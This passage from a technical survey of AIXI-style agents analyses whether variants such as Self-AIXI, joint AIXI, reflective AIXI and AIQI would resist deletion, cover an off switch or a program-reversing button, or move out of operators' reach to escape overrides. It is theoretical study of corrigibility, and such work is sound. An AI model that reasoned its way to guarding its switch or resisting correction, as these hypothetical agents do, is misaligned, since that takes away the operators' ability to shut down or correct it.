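Never moving is worth $R'/(1-\gamma)$. The agent therefore moves only if

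$$R > \frac{2-\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,R',$$

which is 11 times $R'$ when $\gamma = 0.9$ and 101 times when $\gamma = 0.99$.

Orseau doesn't apply this to operators, but it suggests that they should be careful about how they replace a machine. Suppose a copy-centred agent earns 0.5 per step with $\gamma = 0.9$, so its future is worth 5. If the operators move its program to a new computer and erase the old copy in the same step, the agent loses nothing and has no incentive to resist. If they let the old copy run for one more step without reward, the agent's future is worth only 2.5, so it would give up as much as 2.5 to prevent the move, even though both moves end with a single copy running on the new computer. A slot-centred agent resists both moves as strongly as it would resist a permanent shutdown. Erasing every copy is worth 0 to either agent, so a backup that nobody runs doesn't make a shutdown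 any more acceptable to them.

Ordinary AIXI doesn't represent slots. Given a suitable history, it takes whichever action gives more reward in both experiments, even if that action leads to a delayed deletion. It never predicts that it will be the deleted copy, because every history it could have comes from a copy that survived.

In *The Multi-Slot Framework*, a talk about the two papers, Orseau (2014) posed a similar problem for people. Someone duplicates you in your sleep. The copy that wakes in a blue room gets $100,000, and the copy that wakes in a red room is painlessly killed. Suppose you have gone through this on 1,000 nights and woken in the blue room every time. Your memories make the procedure look safe because they include none of the 1,000 deaths in the red room. Orseau asked whether you would accept another night, and whether your answer would change if the two copies swapped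 rooms.

Orseau concluded that an agent's identity depends on what it predicts its future will be. For one kind of slot-centred agent, experience can determine this prediction. The agent cares only about slot 1, doesn't know how the environment assigns slots, and considers only environments that copy and delete as in the second experiment. He proved that if moving and staying give equal reward and someone forces the agent to follow a fixed policy for long enough, it will keep following that policy when no longer forced. The agent assumes that its past behaviour has kept it in slot 1. Under some of its remaining hypotheses, any other behaviour would take it out of that slot, so changing would add risk but no reward. If operators had always moved the agent, it would keep moving voluntarily, but if they had always left it in place, it would refuse to move.

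## Versions of AIXI that model their own actions

Space-time embedding removes actions and percepts. Other researchers have kept both and let the agent form beliefs about its own actions as well as about the world. Such an agent may be able to learn that its actions change when someone presses a certain button. Whether it would guard the button depends on whether it uses those beliefs when it plans. The theorems described below concern prediction and reward in general, and none is about an off switch, so the conclusions about buttons are inferences from the agents' definitions.

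### An oracle that answers questions about its own users

AIXI is too hard to compute to be among its own hypotheses, and adding its policy to them by hand doesn't help. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains why with an example of two agents that model each other. If one agent adds the other's policy to its hypotheses, its beliefs change, and so does its own best policy, which may then be missing from the other agent's hypotheses. The agents need a class of hypotheses that already contains the best policies for agents with beliefs over that class. Game theorists call the problem of finding such a class the grain of truth problem.

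The same difficulty arises in matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. If both players are programs that know each other's code, each can try to run the other, and neither ever finishes. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, avoid the loop with an imaginary device that programs can consult about other programs, including programs that consult the same device. A query consists of a program $M$ and a probability $p$, and the oracle $O$ answers as follows:

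$$P(M = 1) > p \;\Rightarrow\; O(M,p) = 1, \qquad P(M = 1) < p \;\Rightarrow\; O(M,p) = 0.$$

If $M$ returns 1 with probability exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random. This allows for a program that queries the oracle about whether the program itself will return 1 with probability above one half, and then returns the opposite of the answer. If the probability were above one half, the oracle would answer 1 and the program would always return 0, which is a contradiction. A probability below one half leads to a contradiction in the same way. At exactly one half, the oracle can answer 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the program returns 1 half the time. Fallenstein and her co-authors prove that some oracle satisfies these conditions for all programs at once. Two players who consult it in matching pennies each choose heads half the time, which is the game's Nash equilibrium, meaning that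 neither can do better by changing strategy alone.

In *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (2015), Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor gave AIXI and its hypotheses access to the same reflective oracle. The resulting agent, reflective AIXI, can consider worlds that contain other reflective AIXIs. In 2016, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein showed that at least one reflective oracle is limit computable. Wyeth and Hutter point out that a program can therefore approximate reflective AIXI better the longer it runs.

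This weakens one of the operators' defences. If they let a second agent of the same kind decide when to press the button, reflective AIXI can predict that agent as well as anything can. Only acting at random still protects the operators, as in matching pennies.

### What the oracle leaves out

In *Reflective Oracles*, the agent's program is part of a larger program that computes the world. The agent compares actions using a version of the world program that replaces only its present output. Suppose the world contains a machine that will run the agent's code tomorrow, and a button that reverses that code. The agent could then predict tomorrow's outputs and would have a reason to keep the button from being pressed. But Fallenstein and colleagues assume the agent has been given the altered world program, and they don't explain how it would find its own output in a world it has to learn about.

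An agent that learns over many steps brings back AIXI's assumption that nothing can change its own choices. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) defines environments that take the agent's actions as inputs, and an optimal agent that picks the best action at every later step. This agent could know exactly what a button does to another reflective AIXI and still plan as though nothing could change its own choices. It should therefore be as indifferent to Armstrong's reversing button as AIXI is.

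The oracle also changes how an agent can represent a permanent shutdown. When a program might run forever without printing another percept, the oracle distributes the missing probability among the possible percepts. Every hypothesis then predicts that percepts will continue, so the agent can't represent death as missing probability, which is how the theory of Martin and colleagues represents it. The agent can still represent death as a state in which one percept with a reward of 0 repeats forever. But Wyeth's answer to the anvil problem relied partly on programs that stop printing percepts without halting, and the oracle would supply further percepts for those programs, some of which might carry a reward.

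These models do not include a processor that can overheat or lose power. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor acknowledge that the real world contains no reflective oracles, and that real systems will be uncertain about the mathematics they need to predict each other. Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach, but they think its unlimited computing power is a serious limitation because it leaves unclear how the agent would treat improvements to itself.

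### Self-AIXI

Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI in 2023. It has a mixture $\xi$ of hypotheses about the environment, like AIXI, and a second mixture $\zeta$ of hypotheses about its own policy. According to *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025), each candidate policy gains or loses weight depending on how accurately it predicts the agent's actions. Self-AIXI then chooses

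$$a_t \in \arg\max_{a} V_\xi^\zeta(h_{<t}a),$$

where $V_\xi^\zeta(h_{<t}a)$ is the discounted reward it expects if it takes action $a$ now and $\zeta$ supplies all its later actions. AIXI would search for the best later actions instead. Wyeth and colleagues compare this to practical systems that run an expensive search and then train a model to imitate the result. Self-AIXI is the extreme case, with no search left.

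Self-AIXI can represent what Armstrong's button does. Suppose it makes objects for ten steps, and then an operator presses the button. The reversed program destroys objects for ten steps, and then the operator restores the original program. A policy that outputs 1 when the button is up and 0 when it is down has predicted every action, so it gains weight in $\zeta$.

Self-AIXI would also act on this belief. In the example with ten steps and a press after five, it fits the cover when the probability of a press is above 0.1, as Ring and Orseau's modifiable agent does. But Self-AIXI has no variable for its program and only needs to predict the program's outputs. If the reversed program chooses the action with the lowest value, Self-AIXI has a reason to guard the button in that case too.

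The same reasoning applies to overrides that enter the agent's record. In the room where a technician flips half its actions, Self-AIXI would learn that about half of them come out as 0. It would expect a reward of about 0.5 per step if it stayed, so it would leave for the room where the reward is 0.9. In Langlois and Everitt's terms, AIXI resembles Q-learning and Self-AIXI resembles empirical Sarsa. Orseau and Armstrong's method of recording interruptions as the agent's own actions would therefore not stop Self-AIXI from learning to avoid them.

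### One distribution for actions and percepts

Self-AIXI treats its policy and its environment as independent. Wyeth and Hutter's joint AIXI drops this assumption and applies Solomonoff's universal distribution $\xi_U$ to the whole sequence of actions and percepts. Its forecast of the next percept is

$$\xi^U(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t) = \sum_\nu w_\nu\,\frac{\nu(h_{<t}a_t)}{\xi_U(h_{<t}a_t)}\;\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t),$$

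where $w_\nu$ is the prior weight of hypothesis $\nu$. The fraction rewards a hypothesis for predicting actions as well as percepts, including the action $a_t$ that the agent is still considering. This makes joint AIXI a form of evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what one would expect to happen on learning that one had taken it.

Wyeth and Hutter tried to prove that joint AIXI, which models its own actions, can fail to learn. They used a very simple environment, in which the agent outputs a bit and receives the same bit as its reward. If this environment has a prior weight of $2^{-10}$, the probability that ordinary AIXI gives to the whole sequence of correct percepts never falls below about 0.001, whatever the agent does, so its prediction errors must shrink to zero. For joint AIXI, there is an infinite sequence of actions that makes this probability shrink to zero. On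 that sequence, joint AIXI keeps giving too little probability to the copied bit, although a person would notice the pattern within a few steps. The sequence has to be uncomputable, because the universal distribution would learn any computable one.

Solomonoff normalisation changes the result. It divides the probability of each possible next symbol by the sum of all of them, so that they add up to one. With it, joint AIXI learns to predict the percepts of any deterministic environment in its class, whatever actions it takes, as long as the percepts never stop. Since normalisation only removes the missing probability, the original version must have been reserving probability for no further percept, rather than expecting the wrong bit. On Martin and colleagues' reading of that missing probability, unnormalised joint AIXI keeps suspecting that it is about to die, while AIXI becomes ever more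 confident that it will survive. Wyeth and Hutter think the positive result is unlikely to extend to environments that involve chance, but the question is still open.

Neither theorem determines how joint AIXI behaves when it chooses its own actions. Its policy is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so Wyeth and Hutter considered the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions. Joint AIXI might never produce the harmful series when it chooses for itself. The positive result guarantees good predictions of percepts but not of actions, and the fact an agent needs to learn about the reversing button concerns its actions.

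### The reversing button in joint AIXI's plan

In the simplest version of Armstrong's example, the record adds a lot of weight to the hypothesis that the button determines joint AIXI's outputs, but the agent discards this hypothesis when it plans to output a 1 after a press. The result still holds if the hypothesis allows for some noise.

Suppose the agent has seen enough button presses to give a weight of 0.999 to the "button hypothesis", under which it outputs 0 with probability 0.99 after a press. It gives a weight of 0.001 to a rival hypothesis, under which its outputs after a press are fair coin flips. Under both, a 1 adds an object and a 0 removes one. The agent considers a future in which someone presses the button after five steps and the agent then outputs five 1s. The first 1 multiplies the weight of the button hypothesis by 0.01 and that of its rival by 0.5, so the button hypothesis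 falls to about 95 per cent of the total weight. It falls to about 29 per cent after the second 1 and about three in a million after the fifth.

By the end of the plan, the agent is in effect assuming that the button doesn't work. It expects ten objects without a cover and nine with a cover, so it leaves the button uncovered. Even if the planned 1s didn't change the weights, it would still leave the button uncovered, because a 1 has the same effect under both hypotheses.

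Wyeth and Hutter mention a variant that plans only one step ahead, as Self-AIXI does. It predicts what it will output after a press instead of choosing those outputs. If the button is pressed, it expects each of the last five steps to change the object count by about $0.01 - 0.99 = -0.98$, which would leave it with about 0.1 objects. It covers the button once the probability of a press exceeds about 0.1.

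| Agent | Its own later actions, when it plans | After learning what the button does |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective AIXI | chooses the best ones | cannot learn it, leaves the button alone |
| Joint AIXI | chooses the best ones | leaves the button alone |
| Joint AIXI, one step ahead | predicts them | covers the button |
| Self-AIXI | predicts them | covers the button |

Wyeth and Hutter also describe a mixture that they consider arguably more natural than joint AIXI's. It keeps the same hypotheses but updates their weights only on how well they predict percepts, given the actions. An agent with this mixture would ignore the evidence of the twenty outputs. It could represent the button's effect, but even a hundred presses would give it no more reason to believe in that effect.

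### Trusting one's later self

Wyeth combined these ideas in an agent he calls self-reflective AIXI. It predicts actions and percepts as one sequence, as joint AIXI does, and plans one step ahead, as Self-AIXI does. It also uses a reflective oracle, so its own policy is no harder to compute than its hypotheses. With the oracle, using one mixture or two makes little difference, because each version gives every history at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other does.

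Wyeth considers what happens when something corrupts this agent's actions. Suppose programs with access to the oracle can compute the environment, the agent's policy and the corruption, and every action always has at least a small fixed chance of being executed. Then the agent's estimate of each action's value converges to the true value, accounting for future corruption. This result comes closest to a theorem about the reversing button. If operators repeatedly press and release the button, the agent should learn how much reward it loses from a press. The result holds only in the limit, and it doesn't cover a press from which the agent never returns.

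Self-reflective AIXI still assumes that it controls its current action. If an operator always swaps two actions, the agent keeps choosing the one it rates higher and the machine keeps executing the other. A predictable override therefore keeps working for as long as the operator can reach the agent, though the agent has an incentive to get out of reach. Hardened AIXI, which recomputes its past choices, would learn to compensate for the swap.

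Predicting one's own actions has a drawback, which Wyeth illustrates with an example suggested by a researcher who writes as Diffractor. An agent on an island wants to reach another one. It swims very well, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose reaching the other island is worth 10, staying is worth 5 and drowning is worth 0. AIXI would jump in, because it plans to swim. An agent that predicts its own actions, and thinks there is only a 40 per cent chance that it will choose to swim, values the jump at 4. It therefore stays on the island and never finds out that it would have swum.

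The same doubt could keep an agent from guarding its switch. Suppose fitting a cover over the switch takes two steps, each step reduces the agent's total by one object, and a half-fitted cover gives no protection. If there is a 50 per cent chance that the switch is pressed, the agent expects 5 objects if it does nothing, 8 if it finishes the cover and 4 if it stops halfway. It starts only if it thinks it has more than a 25 per cent chance of finishing. Operators would gain little from this, because an agent that has often finished such jobs will expect to finish this one.

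Catt and colleagues argued that Self-AIXI comes to behave like AIXI, but Wyeth found two gaps in the argument. Catt and colleagues assumed that Self-AIXI's hypotheses include its own policy, but didn't construct a class of hypotheses for which this is true. Reflective oracles can now provide one. They also assumed that the agent makes sensible predictions about situations it has never entered, including what it would do in them. Wyeth proposed a theorem that an agent with enough trust in itself acts almost optimally, but later marked it as broken because the agent can underestimate the value of actions it doesn't take.

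### Universes that contain the agent

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, published by a group at Google in November 2025, starts from hypotheses about whole universes, each describing both the agent's behaviour, including how it learns, and its environment. The paper replaces the reflective oracle with a predictor called the Reflective Universal Inductor, which can make predictions about universes containing agents that use the same predictor.

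In this framework, the agent treats its own actions as evidence about the world, and events in the world as evidence about what it will do. The paper's main example is a prisoner's dilemma between two identical copies of an agent. Each copy does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent defects if it treats its choice as independent of its copy's. The embedded agent expects its copy to choose as it does, so it cooperates. It doesn't need to be told that the two are alike, because a universe in which one program drives both agents takes fewer bits to describe than one with two unrelated programs, so the agent considers it more likely from the start.

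This may answer Bensinger's complaint that AIXI can watch technicians reverse the program of an identical robot and learn nothing about itself. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to describe a second program from scratch and 20 bits to state that both robots run the same one. A universe with a shared program then starts with $2^{980}$ times the weight of one that describes the two programs separately. If the button in that universe is also a single mechanism that acts on the shared program, the other robot's reversal is evidence about what the agent would do after a press. The agent could learn in the same way from another robot's permanent shutdown, an event that its own history can never contain.

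Whether it would guard the button again depends on how it plans. The paper allows its agents either to plan optimally or to act on predictions of their own behaviour, as Self-AIXI does. The calculation for joint AIXI implies that an agent that expects to choose all its later actions would leave the button alone, while one that predicts them would cover it. The paper's guarantees don't establish either result, because the paper excludes policies that the environment can modify.

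### Guarding the button without a self-model

Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, close Self-AIXI's gap about unvisited situations by making the agent occasionally act at random. They prove that, if the agent's policy is among its hypotheses, this version comes within a small margin of optimal behaviour in every environment in its class, without assuming anything about what it would do in situations it hasn't entered. The margin depends on how often the agent acts at random.

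This agent never stops exploring, so it will eventually disable any switch it keeps getting the chance to disable, like the exploring agents that Cohen and colleagues studied. The proof also requires that the agent's own policy produce its actions, so it doesn't cover histories in which operators have swapped the program.

Kim and Lee mainly study a new agent, AIQI, that models neither its environment nor its policy. It predicts the total reward that will follow each possible action and usually takes the action with the highest prediction. Their theorem allows random actions in at most one step in a thousand when the discount factor is 0.9 and the margin is 0.1 on a scale where returns lie between 0 and 1.

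AIQI can't represent the fact that pressing the reversing button changes its actions, but it should still learn to guard the button. Suppose it receives a reward for each object it makes, operators sometimes press the button for a while, and AIQI sometimes covers the button by chance. Later rewards are lower when the button is uncovered, so AIQI learns to predict more reward from covering it. It can learn this without identifying whether the loss came from its own outputs, from decay or from the operators.

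Kim and Lee also show that when another policy has produced AIQI's history, AIQI tends to pick the action that would be best if that policy continued, which may be far from the best it could do by itself. If operators have overridden it for a long time, it will value each action as though the overrides will continue. AIXI, by contrast, learns to act optimally from a history that another policy produced in every class of environments where some agent can do so. It does this by assuming that it will choose its own later actions, which is also why it leaves the reversing button alone.
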